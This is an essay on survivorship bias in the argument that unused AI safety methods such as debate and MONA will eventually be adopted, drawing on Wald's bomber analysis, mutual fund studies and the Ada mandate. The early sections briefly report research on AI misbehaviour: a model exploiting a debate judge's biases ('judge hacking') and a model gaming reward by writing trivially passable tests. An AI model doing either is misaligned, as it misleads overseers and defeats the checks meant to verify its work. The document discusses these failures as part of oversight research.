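# Survivorship bias in the argument that unused safety methods are eventually adopted

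## What is argued from safety methods that were adopted late?

A safety method is a technique, device, language or procedure proposed mainly to prevent accidents, failures or attacks. Adoption means routine use by a substantial share of the organisations its inventors had in mind. Adoption is late if it follows a long period in which the method was available but few organisations used it. Some methods are never adopted. A shelved method is one that its developers have worked out and published but that organisations do not routinely use.

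Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has its own shelved methods, and the people who do or fund that research have to decide whether to go on with them. One argument for going on comes from history. The usual precedents are airbags in cars, probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power (estimating how likely chains of faults are to end in an accident), hand hygiene in hospitals and the encryption of web traffic. A precedent list is a set of such cases that somebody cites as grounds for expecting more of them. The argument has four steps:

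1. AI laboratories do not routinely use a certain oversight method today.
2. Other safety methods waited decades with few users, and organisations then adopted them.
3. Present disuse therefore does not settle whether laboratories will use this method later.
4. Research on the method may therefore still pay off.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction, since different authors present its steps separately. It also needs two assumptions that are easy to leave unstated. Research done now must make later adoption more likely, earlier or better, and adoption must happen while it can still prevent harm.

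### Scalable oversight and the reasons for leaving it unused

Most of the methods at issue belong to scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Developers train today's models largely on feedback. People rate a model's answers, or a program tests them, and training makes answers like the well-rated ones more common. This requires a person or program that can tell good answers from bad ones. For tasks without such a check, the default is to train on the tasks that do have one, use the model on the others as well, and "hope that it works out", as Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it in his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. Scalable oversight has a harder goal, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes as enabling an overseer with far fewer resources than the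 system to evaluate and steer it, even when the overseer cannot reproduce its reasoning.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one such method. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a long computer program contains a security hole, but doesn't have time to read all of it. Two instances of the same powerful model take opposite sides. The first names a function that accepts unchecked input. The second replies that an earlier function has already filtered the input. The first then points to a path through the program that skips the filter. The dispute now concerns only a few lines, which the judge can read herself. She picks a winner, and if the developers are using debate for training, the winner gets the reward. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the same arrangement in general terms, as a structured argument between powerful but untrusted models, refereed by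 a judge, over a question with two possible answers.

Debate works only if exposing a false claim in front of the judge is easier than defending one, which remains unproven for hard tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical, with little validation at scale, and notes that the human judges the arguments rather than the task itself. A system might therefore learn to exploit the judge's prior beliefs and biases, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) discusses as judge hacking. So a laboratory may leave debate unused because nobody has yet got it to work reliably, which is a different situation from that of a historical device that worked but cost too much.

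Some safety methods are also harder to adopt because they need more resources or lower the performance that a laboratory can measure. A debate, for example, takes two models and a judge where a single rating might have been enough. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had this problem with a method related to scalable oversight, which they developed at Google DeepMind. Their training method confines the system to plans that the overseer understands, rather than extending what the overseer can check. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, pushes a system towards whatever actions bring the highest total reward over many later steps, even if no human understands the plan. MONA rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, but not for its actual later outcomes.

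In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to satisfy them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Under MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did much better on a separate set of good tests. A laboratory that looked only at the measured reward would have rejected the better method. MONA can also lose real performance. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system trained with it will miss strategies that are incomprehensible but happen to be very good. People in the field call such a loss an alignment tax, alignment being the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

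Competition makes it harder for companies to accept the extra expense or delay of a safety method. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argue that competing companies often put low development costs and an early launch ahead of the safest product. They give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, attributing two crashes within five months, which killed 346 people, to shortcuts Boeing took to keep up with its rivals. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation, cautious laboratories adopt safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones do neither and take the lead. (The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) On this view, adopting safety methods can do harm if only some laboratories do it.

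### Who defends research for later use

In a review of the field commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens writes that technical and policy research "only reduce risk when governments and AI companies actually adopt their recommendations". Anyone working on an unused method therefore needs some explanation of how it will be adopted.

Several defenders of unused safety methods argue for them without appealing to history. Farquhar and colleagues say plainly that "we do not recommend that today's systems be trained with MONA", their own method. They think today's risks are too limited to justify its drawbacks, but they expect AI to outgrow the human ability to detect its failures and want to understand suitable training methods "ahead of time". Since they don't propose using MONA yet, its disuse doesn't count against their argument. Their argument depends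 on a forecast about future AI systems, and the history of airbags is not evidence for or against that forecast.

UK AISI's alignment team similarly argues for debate on the basis of what it could achieve if researchers solved its open problems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lays out what a developer would have to show in order to argue from debate that a system is safe. The developer would have to show that the system has become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that its honesty will not decline significantly once it is in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. The sketch then lists the open problems that stand in the way. In the post that presents it, UK AISI calls debate "a promising method" and says that it wants to "dramatically scale up" research on it.

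The closest match to the historical argument is in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). One of its strategies for influencing future AI systems is "Prepare for Crises", an idea taken from the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman held that only a crisis produces real change and that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that "proactively creating and refining safety methods can be highly influential". Their example is anomaly detection, software that flags unusual inputs or behaviour, which they suggest could be "simple and reliable enough for inclusion in regulation" by the time of a future crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued a year earlier that robust safety regulation almost always follows a catastrophe, and that regulators can set higher standards if researchers already have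 "ready-made safety solutions" to offer.

This is a real mechanism for late adoption, and it explains how a method could go unused for years and then spread quickly. But we can't infer from it how often unused methods are adopted, because the people in charge take up only some of the many ideas available when a crisis comes. Friedman was also writing about political and economic change, where the alternatives are policies rather than engineering techniques.

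These authors also use the history of the internet, which supports a different conclusion. Its early designers did not build in security, and decades of patches have not made up for that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws the same lesson and argues that lawmakers should act while a policy window is open. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. This evidence supports doing safety research soon, but it offers little reassurance to researchers whose methods are unused, because a method adopted after twenty years will have missed most of those decisions. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that adding safety features late is "at times simply infeasible".

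Other historical examples fit the argument less closely. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, by the technology company AE Studio, recalls that military leaders at first dismissed the group behind the F-16 fighter as naive. It uses the case to argue that apparent constraints can become competitive advantages, but the group's theory concerned combat performance, so the F-16 is not an example of a safety method. RealClearMarkets' opinion piece *AI Doomsayers Shouldn't Fear Human Progress* (2023) notes that the modern seat belt dates from 1959, some five decades after Ford's Model T. DA Leadership Institute's blog post *AI & the automobile* (2026) stresses that seat belts, airbags and crash tests did not exist when the car was new. These two pieces measure the time from a hazard to the invention of its remedy, but step 2 of the argument needs the time from the invention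 to its routine use, which may be much shorter.

Two medical advances were adopted late. AI Impacts' *Alexander Fleming antibiotic resistance and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk* (2023) recounts that penicillin went largely unnoticed for about a decade after its discovery in 1928, until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up. Penicillin, as a drug that cures infections, does not meet the definition of a safety method, but hand hygiene clearly does. Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran's *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* presents Semmelweis as the champion of hand hygiene long before it was widely accepted. It is a historical review and makes no argument about AI.

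A critic within the field distrusts this way of justifying research. *What just happened?* argues that "it's easy to generate rationalizations for why a given line of research is impactful", because the future could unfold in so many ways that a researcher can always find one in which the work matters. Its example is scalable oversight, for which three proposals, including debate, were in circulation around 2018. According to the essay, the theoretical merits of these proposals were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering that the same researchers went on to do, which was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers that people prefer. This is one participant's hostile account, but the general warning is fair, because a story in which a method eventually finds its users is easy to invent.

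### Possible, common, or likely for this method

The precedents could support any of three claims, and people who cite them rarely specify which.

The weakest claim is that late adoption is possible. One genuine case proves it, and the usual list of examples probably contains at least one. That answers anyone who thinks a method with no users after ten years can never have any. It helps a funder very little, because she needs to know how likely adoption is. If she values a project at the benefit of adoption multiplied by its probability, a one in two chance makes the project worth fifty times as much as a one in a hundred chance, even though late adoption is possible in both cases.

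The next claim, that late adoption is common, concerns a base rate, which is the share of all relevant cases in which an outcome occurs. Calculating it requires counting both the shelved methods that were later adopted and those that never were, but a list of precedents contains only the first kind. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a selection while ignoring those that did not. Here the cases are selected for having been adopted, so the list could look the same whether most shelved methods were eventually adopted or hardly any were.

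Researchers need the strongest claim, that late adoption is likely for this particular method. Supporting it takes a base rate and a reason to think that the method resembles the past cases behind that rate, which are called the reference class. The choice of reference class is open to dispute. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) presents AI safety as "an organic evolution of traditional technological safety research", which would put debate in the same class as airbags and reactor analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, write that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and they expect software methods to fail in the same way on machine learning. Both remarks are about how the methods work, and organisations might still adopt very different methods at similar rates. But a training procedure has more in common with a programming language or a technique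 for proving software correct than with an airbag, because its users have to change how they build the product. The adoption record of such languages and proof techniques therefore deserves more weight here than that of car parts.

Timing also matters to the third claim. Dickens allows that transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society, may be a decade or less away. If it is, a method that takes several decades to be adopted, as the precedents did, will come too late to help with the systems it was meant for.

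The strength of the argument depends on what share of all shelved safety methods, including those never adopted, eventually came into routine use, how long that took, and how far that rate applies to research on overseeing AI.

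## How does a list of successes mislead, and what can it still prove?

Before a safety method can appear on a precedent list, somebody has to propose it, organisations have to adopt it, historians, engineers or journalists have to write about it, and someone defending an unused method has to find and cite it. Adoption makes a method easier to write about and find. A device in wide use leaves sales figures, regulations, accident statistics and people who remember its introduction, whereas a method that nobody took up may leave a single technical report. Someone searching for late adoptions will pass over that report even if they find it, because it doesn't describe one.

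The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (first published in 1962) is the standard work on how new practices spread, described a related problem in his field, which he called pro-innovation bias. Researchers tended to assume that an innovation ought to spread, and they mostly studied innovations that had. He explained that successful spread leaves a record that researchers can reconstruct years later, while failed spread leaves much less. One of his best-known cases is a failed two-year campaign in a Peruvian village, which persuaded eleven of about 200 families to boil their drinking water. Boiling water is a cheap and effective safety method, but a list of successful public health measures would not include that campaign.

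### Wald's bombers

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is a story about American bombers in the Second World War. Officers see that returning planes have most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they plan to armour the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there are the ones that did not return.

The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the surviving documents and found "very little evidence for the best bits". Wald wrote highly technical memoranda on aircraft damage around 1943, as a member of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, but they do not advise the military on armour or anything else. As far as anyone knows, the pictures of bullet-riddled planes that accompany the story online are not his. But W. Allen Wallis, a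 colleague in the group, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of each part. The central idea is therefore well supported, but there is hardly any evidence that Wald corrected the officers and they followed his advice. According to the Center for Naval Analyses, analysts applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

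Wald's own calculation teaches more than the legend does. In a made-up example in Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (reprinted 1980), 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of these, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 41 missing planes, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, however many it has already taken. If q were one half, only half the planes hit once would return, so the 68 that did return would stand for 136. In general, the planes that return with one hit stand for 68/q planes, those with two hits for 29/q², and so on. These must add up to the 160 planes that enemy fire hit:

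68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is q = 0.85, so about 15% of single hits bring a plane down.

Wald then divides the plane into parts. The engines make up 27% of its surface, so he assumes they receive 27% of the hits, but they have only 19% of the hits on returning planes. The fuselage has 35% of the surface and 39% of the hits on returning planes. For each part, Wald multiplies 0.85 by the ratio of the observed share of hits to the expected share. He finds that a plane survives an engine hit with probability 0.61 and a fuselage hit with probability 0.95, so an engine hit is about eight times as likely as a fuselage hit to bring the plane down.

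For his analysis, Wald needed to know how many planes had set out and where enemy fire hit them, and he could learn neither by inspecting the returning planes. If all the holes in those planes are in one area, either the enemy never hits the other area or every plane hit there is lost, and the holes fit both explanations equally well. Wald suggested working out where hits fall from the known spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets. The compiler of a precedent list usually has no equivalent of either fact. Nobody has recorded how many safety methods inventors proposed, or measured how much more likely an adopted method is to end up in the histories than an unused one.

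The memoranda themselves survived a similar selection. Casselman recounts that Wallis found a box of the group's loose papers when he moved house and gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. DePoy judged most of them not worth preserving and kept only a package of items by Wald.

### From the remembered rate to the true rate

The effect of such a filter on an adoption rate takes one line of algebra. Let p be the true share of methods that organisations eventually adopt. Let a be the chance that people remember an adopted method, and b the chance that they remember an unadopted one. Then the share of adopted methods among those that people remember is

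p·a / (p·a + (1−p)·b)

Wald uses an equation of the same form, with hits on a part of the plane in place of adopted methods and the plane's chance of returning in place of a method's chance of being remembered.

Suppose organisations adopt 10 of 100 methods, so p is 0.1. Writers cover 80% of the adopted methods, and a later search finds all of those, so a is 0.8. Writers cover 20% of the unadopted methods, and a later search finds one in five of those, so b is 0.04. People then remember 8 of the 10 adopted methods and, on average, 3.6 of the 90 others. Adopted methods make up 69% of the remembered ones (8 out of 11.6), although the true adoption rate is 10%. A historian who counted every remembered case carefully and honestly would still get 69%.

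The filter multiplies the odds of adoption by the ratio of a to b, so only that ratio matters. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 20, so the remembered odds are 20 to 9. The table shows the remembered rate for other values.

| True adoption rate | Adopted methods 5 times as likely to be remembered | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
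| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

If half of the methods historians remember were successes, the true success rate could be about 5% if successes are 20 times as likely to be remembered as failures, or about 1% if they are 100 times as likely. If we knew that ratio, we could work backwards to the true rate, as Wald did for the bombers.

People also remember failures, sometimes better than successes. Airships, for example, are more famous than most technologies that work. The values 0.8 and 0.04 are assumptions for the example, and in a field with many notorious failures the ratio could be close to 1 or even below it. But most notorious failures were technologies that people built and used on a large scale, and a technique that never left the laboratory is unlikely to become notorious. A precedent list is a simpler case because its author includes only late successes, so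 b is zero and the apparent rate is 100% whether the true rate is 90% or 1%.

### The size of the bias in mutual funds

Finance is one of the few fields where researchers have measured survivorship bias against a nearly complete record. Managers of mutual funds, which invest pooled money in shares or bonds, tend to close a fund that performs badly or merge it into another. Many commercial databases then drop the fund, so average returns calculated from them are too high.

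Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, dealt with survivorship bias by following a cohort, a set of cases chosen by a rule that ignores their later success. Their cohort was the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they kept it in the data by using the terms of the merger to work out what its investors had received. Their most quoted estimate of the bias is 0.9 percentage points a year. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, gives the range of their estimates as zero to two points, and reports 0.8 and 1.4 from two other studies of the period. Dimensional, a fund manager with a commercial interest in the subject, gives more recent figures in *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, which compares the returns of actively managed US share funds from 1991 to 2020 with a benchmark. The median surviving fund fell short by 0.84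 points a year and the median of all funds, including the closed ones, by 1.44, so leaving out the closed funds hid about two fifths of the shortfall.

The bias also depends on the length of the period studied. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (the 2002 journal version), found a bias of 0.07 points a year in one-year samples, rising to about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Their explanation is that managers seem to close funds after several years of poor results rather than one, so a short sample contains few of the closures that its bad years will lead to. This is a concern for precedent lists, which reach back many decades and so give failures plenty of time to disappear.

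These percentages are errors in average returns, so they do not carry over to adoption rates. The fund counts are a closer comparison. Carhart and colleagues collected 2,071 share funds that had operated at some time between 1962 and 1995, of which 1,346 were still running at the end. A database of current funds would have included only those 1,346, making the survival rate look like 100% when it was 65%. Even for this carefully assembled collection, the researchers could find no returns for 53 of the closed funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source. Unlike fund managers, who have to report to their investors, inventors of unused safety methods don't have to report to anyone, so the gaps in the history of safety methods are probably much larger.

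### How much five successes prove

Suppose somebody presents five safety methods that were adopted late, and we want to compare the hypothesis that organisations eventually adopt 50% of shelved methods with the hypothesis that they adopt 5%. By Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the probability of the evidence under the first, divided by its probability under the second.

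If the presenter had drawn five shelved methods at random and all five had been successes, the evidence would favor the first hypothesis by 100,000 to 1. The probability of five successes in a row is 0.5⁵, about 3%, under the first hypothesis and 0.05⁵, about 3 in 10 million, under the second.

If the presenter instead searched 200 shelved methods for successes and stopped at five, the relevant probability is that of finding at least five among the 200. With a 50% success rate, this is practically certain. With a 5% rate, we expect ten successes, and the probability of at least five is still 97%. The ratio of these two probabilities falls to about 1.03 to 1, so a listener who first thought the two rates equally likely should now assign a probability of 50.7% to the higher rate.

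| How the five successes came to light | Probability if the rate is 50% | Probability if the rate is 5% | Support for 50% over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five methods drawn at random, all successes | 3.1% | 0.00003% | 100,000 to 1 |
| At least five found among 20 methods | 99.4% | 0.26% | about 390 to 1 |
| At least five found among 200 methods | nearly 100% | 97.4% | 1.03 to 1 |

The five methods may be the same in each row, but the number of cases the presenter looked through differs. People who cite precedents hardly ever state that number. They may not know it, since they often take their examples from books and conversations in which other people have already done the searching.

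A list of precedents can rule out the lowest success rates if the number of methods searched is known, but it can't establish whether the actual rate is low or high. Five known successes among 200 methods mean that at least 2.5% of them succeeded. Five or more successes would occur only about 5% of the time at a success rate of 1%, and almost always at 50%, so the list favours 50% over 1% by about 19 to 1. If the pool was 2,000 methods, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.25%.

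### A deliberate search for precedents

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) is an unusually open search for historical precedents. The group wanted to know whether anyone had successfully prepared for a severe and novel threat decades ahead, as people working on risks from AI are trying to do. It spent 10 to 20 hours on 20 leads and published the whole list, including the disappointing ones, so readers know how many leads it considered.

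AI Impacts also chose its cases without regard to whether they had worked. One researcher spent about half an hour on each case and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, such as how novel and how severe the threat was. The most heavily weighted criterion was how many years in advance people acted, followed by how little feedback they had while developing a solution. A high score meant that the effort resembled current work on AI, whether or not it succeeded. The group said it wanted to find failed attempts and learn why they failed, and its list includes preparations based on mistaken forecasts, such as those inspired by the book *The Population Bomb*.

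AI Impacts found no clear example of what it was looking for. The benchmark was an earlier case study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. His actions scored 7.24, and none of the 20 leads scored higher. The closest, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance, which the group later studied separately. The group thought six cases might turn out to be examples on further investigation. It stresses that the scores are rough, and most of the cases had a plausible range that ran from below 5.7 to well above it.

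Although the scoring did not depend on success, the search for leads was still open to survivorship bias. AI Impacts searched the internet, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a bounty for good suggestions, all of which favour events that somebody remembers. After 45 minutes, the researcher had found too little information to score one lead, a 2006 conference on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, so its obscurity kept it out of the comparison.

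Survivorship bias may also affect the survey's main finding, that most of the historical efforts had received far more feedback than people expect for AI. AI Impacts considers two explanations. Feedback may be more common than it looks in advance, in which case people preparing for AI can expect some too, or AI may be unusual. Both explanations depend on the 20 leads being representative. But efforts with regular feedback produce results that people can write down, so they are more likely to be recorded. The survey cannot separate this effect from the other two explanations. It also does not give a success rate, since it was not designed to count successes.

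### Why the causes of success are hard to see

Selecting successes also distorts conclusions about why methods succeed. Many histories of safety methods include an accident shortly before adoption, so readers may conclude that an accident is what gets an unused method adopted. Suppose again that organisations adopted 10 of 100 methods, and that an accident came before 9 of the 10 adoptions. People who study only the adopted methods will see a strong pattern, but to interpret it they also need to know how many of the other 90 methods remained unused after a similar accident.

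- If an accident of the relevant kind also happened in 81 of those 90 cases, then organisations adopted 9 of 90 methods after an accident and 1 of 10 without one. The rate is 10% either way, and accidents made no difference.
- If an accident happened in only 9 of the 90 cases, then organisations adopted 9 of 18 methods after an accident and 1 of 82 without one. The rates are 50% and about 1%, and accidents look very important.

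A list of adopted methods can look the same whether most unused methods are eventually adopted or only a few are. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that robust safety regulation almost always follows a catastrophe has the same limitation, because it concerns how often a catastrophe came before regulation. A researcher who hopes the next catastrophe will bring her method into use needs to know how often a catastrophe is followed by regulation, and which of the available methods that regulation requires.

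The political scientist Barbara Geddes demonstrated this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, seen that their governments kept labour unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. When Geddes looked at a wider range of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared, because many slow-growing countries had repressed labour too.

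Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that a harmful practice can even look good when failures are missing from the sample. For example, a risky strategy might make a few companies very successful and bankrupt many others. The bankrupt companies disappear, so managers looking for companies to imitate see mostly survivors. Among the survivors, companies that took the risk have done better than those that played safe, so the managers conclude that the strategy works, even if it lowers a company's results on average.

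A list of safety methods that were adopted late can't show that persistence helps, even if their inventors kept going for decades while nobody listened. Every method on the list went unused for a long time by definition, and the inventors of methods that never caught on may have been just as persistent. Testing whether persistence helps would require comparing how often methods were adopted when their developers continued and when they gave up.

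Hindsight also encourages the pro-innovation bias that Rogers described. Once a method is known to work, the people who declined to use it look stubborn or ignorant. Some of them may have had good reasons at the time, such as cost or weak evidence, and the same objections would have been right about a different method that didn't work. Someone who reads only success stories learns to treat resistance as a sign that the inventor is ahead of her time, although people also resist methods that don't work.

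### What the successes can still prove

Defenders of precedent lists can answer that they only wanted a counterexample to the claim that unused methods stay unused, and never claimed to estimate how often such methods are adopted. One genuine case is enough for that, however hard anyone had to search for it. For a case to count, the method must have been available in a usable form during the years it went unused, and what organisations finally adopted must be recognisably the same method.

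A single case can refute other general claims too. One method that spread without an accident disproves the claim that only an accident leads to adoption, and the claim that companies never voluntarily accept a safety method that raises their costs is false if even one company has done so. Successes can therefore show that a condition is not necessary for adoption, though they are poor evidence of which conditions are sufficient.

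Successful cases can also show how adoption works. A historian who follows one method closely can find out what changed before it was adopted, such as whether the price fell, a regulator acted, a trial convinced the doubters, or a rival method failed. Documents from the time may reveal what the decision-makers were thinking, and this evidence does not depend on the case being typical. If the records show that buyers had always wanted a device but could not test whether it worked, developers of a similar method have reason to build a test for it.

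Before anyone relies on the mechanism to get a method adopted, it still needs checking against failures, and those failures need a selection rule too. Vaclav Smil's book *Invention and Innovation*, for example, covers inventions that turned out to be harmful, that disappointed or that have yet to arrive. According to Achintya Rao's review, *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Smil picks a handful of examples of each and admits that he could have chosen others. His cases, which include leaded petrol and airships, can show how a promising technology fails, but counting them wouldn't help estimate a failure rate, just as counting a list of precedents doesn't help estimate a success rate.

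## What happened to the Ada mandate?

Hendrycks and Mazeika hope to have safety methods ready to include in regulation when a crisis comes. The US Department of Defense went further with Ada, a programming language it commissioned in the 1970s. The Department began requiring Ada in 1983, Congress wrote the requirement into law in 1990, and the Department dropped it in 1997. Ada's history tests the idea that making a method compulsory secures its continued use.

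### What Ada was built to prevent

The Department mainly wanted to save money. In 1974 it expected to spend more than $3 billion a year on software, in over 300 programming languages or versions of them, according to *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review by a committee of software experts, cites an estimate of at least 450 and says nobody ever made a thorough count. Every language needed its own tools and trained staff, and often only a system's original developer could maintain it. Reliability was a central aim of Ada's design, but its sponsors put cost first, so Ada fits the definition of a safety method less neatly than an airbag does.

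In 1977 the Department paid four companies to draw up competing designs. Two years later it chose the one by Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull. The language makes a programmer state what kind of thing each piece of data is, and it treats different kinds as incompatible even if the computer stores them in the same way. This is called strong type checking. Suppose a program works out how far an aircraft is above the ground:

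```
type Feet   is new Float;
type Metres is new Float;

Altitude  : Feet   := 10_000.0;
Terrain   : Metres := 2_500.0;
Clearance : Feet   := Altitude - Terrain;
```

An Ada compiler rejects the last line because it subtracts metres from feet. In C, which became Ada's main rival, both values would normally be plain numbers, so the program would compile and report a clearance of 7,500 feet. The ground is actually at about 8,200 feet, and the true clearance is about 1,800. Ada catches the mistake only if the programmer declares feet and metres as separate types instead of ordinary numbers.

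Ada also checks how the parts of a large program fit together. Each module has a specification, which lists the operations that other modules may use and the data those operations take. The compiler compares every call with the specification, so two contractors who disagree about what one module passes to another can find out before either has finished writing the code.

Other errors depend on values known only when the program runs. If an aircraft has eight weapon stations and a faulty calculation gives station nine, a C program may read or overwrite whatever lies next in memory. An Ada program instead raises an exception, a signal that the programmer can handle with recovery instructions. But an exception doesn't repair anything by itself. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its navigation software, written in Ada, had to convert a number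 too large for the space reserved for the result. The software raised an exception, but the engineers had provided no recovery for that conversion, and the navigation computers shut down.

### From a directive to an act of Congress

The Department began trying to limit its programming languages before Ada existed. Directive 5000.29 of 1976 required developers to use a language from an approved list unless they could show that another was more cost-effective. The Department then found that no available language met its needs for embedded systems (computers built into larger equipment such as weapons) and decided to design one.

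The US Department of Defense approved Ada as a military standard in 1980. In June 1983 Richard DeLauer, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered that Ada become "the single, common computer programming language for Defense mission-critical applications". The order covered programmes entering advanced development from January 1984 and those entering full-scale engineering from July. GAO found that the order rested on a proposed revision of an older instruction, and that the Department never made the revision final. Systems written in Ada remained a minority.

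Directive 3405.1 of April 1987 replaced the proposal and went further. It required Ada for intelligence systems, the command of forces and weapons, and for all other software unless another approved language would cost less over the software's lifetime. According to GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), the Army and Air Force took the rule to cover both weapons and information systems, while the Navy took it to cover only weapons.

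Congressional negotiators complained that the Department still used too many other languages and was delaying the savings, according to explanatory text that Feldman (1990) reposted to an online discussion group in *Legislative Mandate for Ada*. Congress then required Ada in section 8092 of the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1991* (U.S. Congress, 1990). From June 1991, "all Department of Defense software shall be written in the programming language Ada" where this was cost-effective and no designated official had granted an exemption. Feldman was already wondering how big a loophole "cost-effective" would be.

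### Why so few waivers meant evasion

Three years after the law took effect, Ada was still far from being the single common language. The National Research Council took its usage figures from a survey by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Department. As of 1994, 79% of mission-critical software was in third-generation languages, which are general-purpose languages such as Ada, C and Fortran. Of that code, 33% was in Ada, 37% in other approved languages, 22% in C, which the Department had never put on its approved list, and 3% in C++. Ada therefore accounted for about 26% of all mission-critical code (0.79 × 0.33).

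The survey's abstract, which Wheeler reproduces, shows that the researchers drew their weapons systems from budget requests above $15 million for development or $25 million for procurement. The percentages therefore describe big programmes, and they cover existing code rather than code being written at the time. The researchers also found that Ada was the most common language used to modernise weapons systems.

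A project that wanted to use another language needed a waiver. The services had granted 31 since 1992, with 14 each from the Navy and the Air Force and three from the Army. The committee concluded that only a very small percentage of the projects that avoided Ada had asked for one. Widespread compliance does not explain the low number, because it would have put most of the code written since 1987 in Ada, and two thirds of the third-generation code was in other languages. Refusals do not explain it either, because the services approved most of the requests they received.

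Some of the code in other languages was legitimate because it was older than the directive or fell under the exemptions for commercial products and software that contractors maintained themselves. The C code is harder to justify, because a waiver could only permit a language from the approved list, and C was not on it. The military still had two lines of C for every three lines of Ada.

Witnesses told the committee that many projects ignored the waiver process or manipulated it. They said some managers feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them, and a few of these used Ada where it was a poor choice. For example, they turned down good tools for building screen displays because the tools did not produce Ada code. The committee doubted that the senior officials who handled waiver requests had the expertise to judge all the requests they would have received if every project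 had complied. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver. A few months later, Ralph Crafts, who sold Ada tools, told the trade journalist John Keller that "we haven't had an enforced mandate".

For much of this time, the Department could not have measured compliance. When GAO asked in October 1987 for a list of all projects using or planning to use Ada, it received one with 123 projects. By March 1988 it had learned of another 75, and it gave up trying to count them all. Of the 100 projects GAO examined, 13 were complete, and most of those were studies or software tools rather than working systems.

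### Why Ada did not spread further

The Department had hoped that commercial programmers would also adopt Ada, which would have given it cheaper tools and a larger pool of staff, but most did not. The consultant Capers Jones, whose figures the National Research Council used, estimated that 2% of all computer applications in the United States were written in Ada and that fewer than 5% of professional programmers used it. In two newspapers' job advertisements from 1996, fewer than 3% of the references to languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23% each for C and C++. Ada was important mainly to the military, which had nearly 50 million lines of mission-critical Ada code.

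Poor timing did much to undermine the mandate. Ada was difficult to translate into machine instructions, and toolmakers needed several years after 1980 to produce compilers fit for serious work. The early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive, so DeLauer's order arrived before many contractors could easily comply. Many technical organisations evaluated Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. By the time Ada's compilers were as good as those for other languages, these organisations had little reason to look again. C compilers were also easier to build and sold in larger numbers, so a new microprocessor usually got a C compiler first and an Ada compiler last.

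Few students learned Ada. A survey of more than 2,300 colleges and universities with computing courses found that only 285 taught any Ada. Six of the 53 leading American computer science programmes taught it. Employers couldn't easily hire Ada programmers, and programmers had little reason to learn a language that might tie them to a shrinking defence industry. By 1996, the number of institutions teaching Ada had risen by 47% in under three years, and a free compiler had removed much of the expense, but the committee doubted that the trend would last without the Department's sponsorship.

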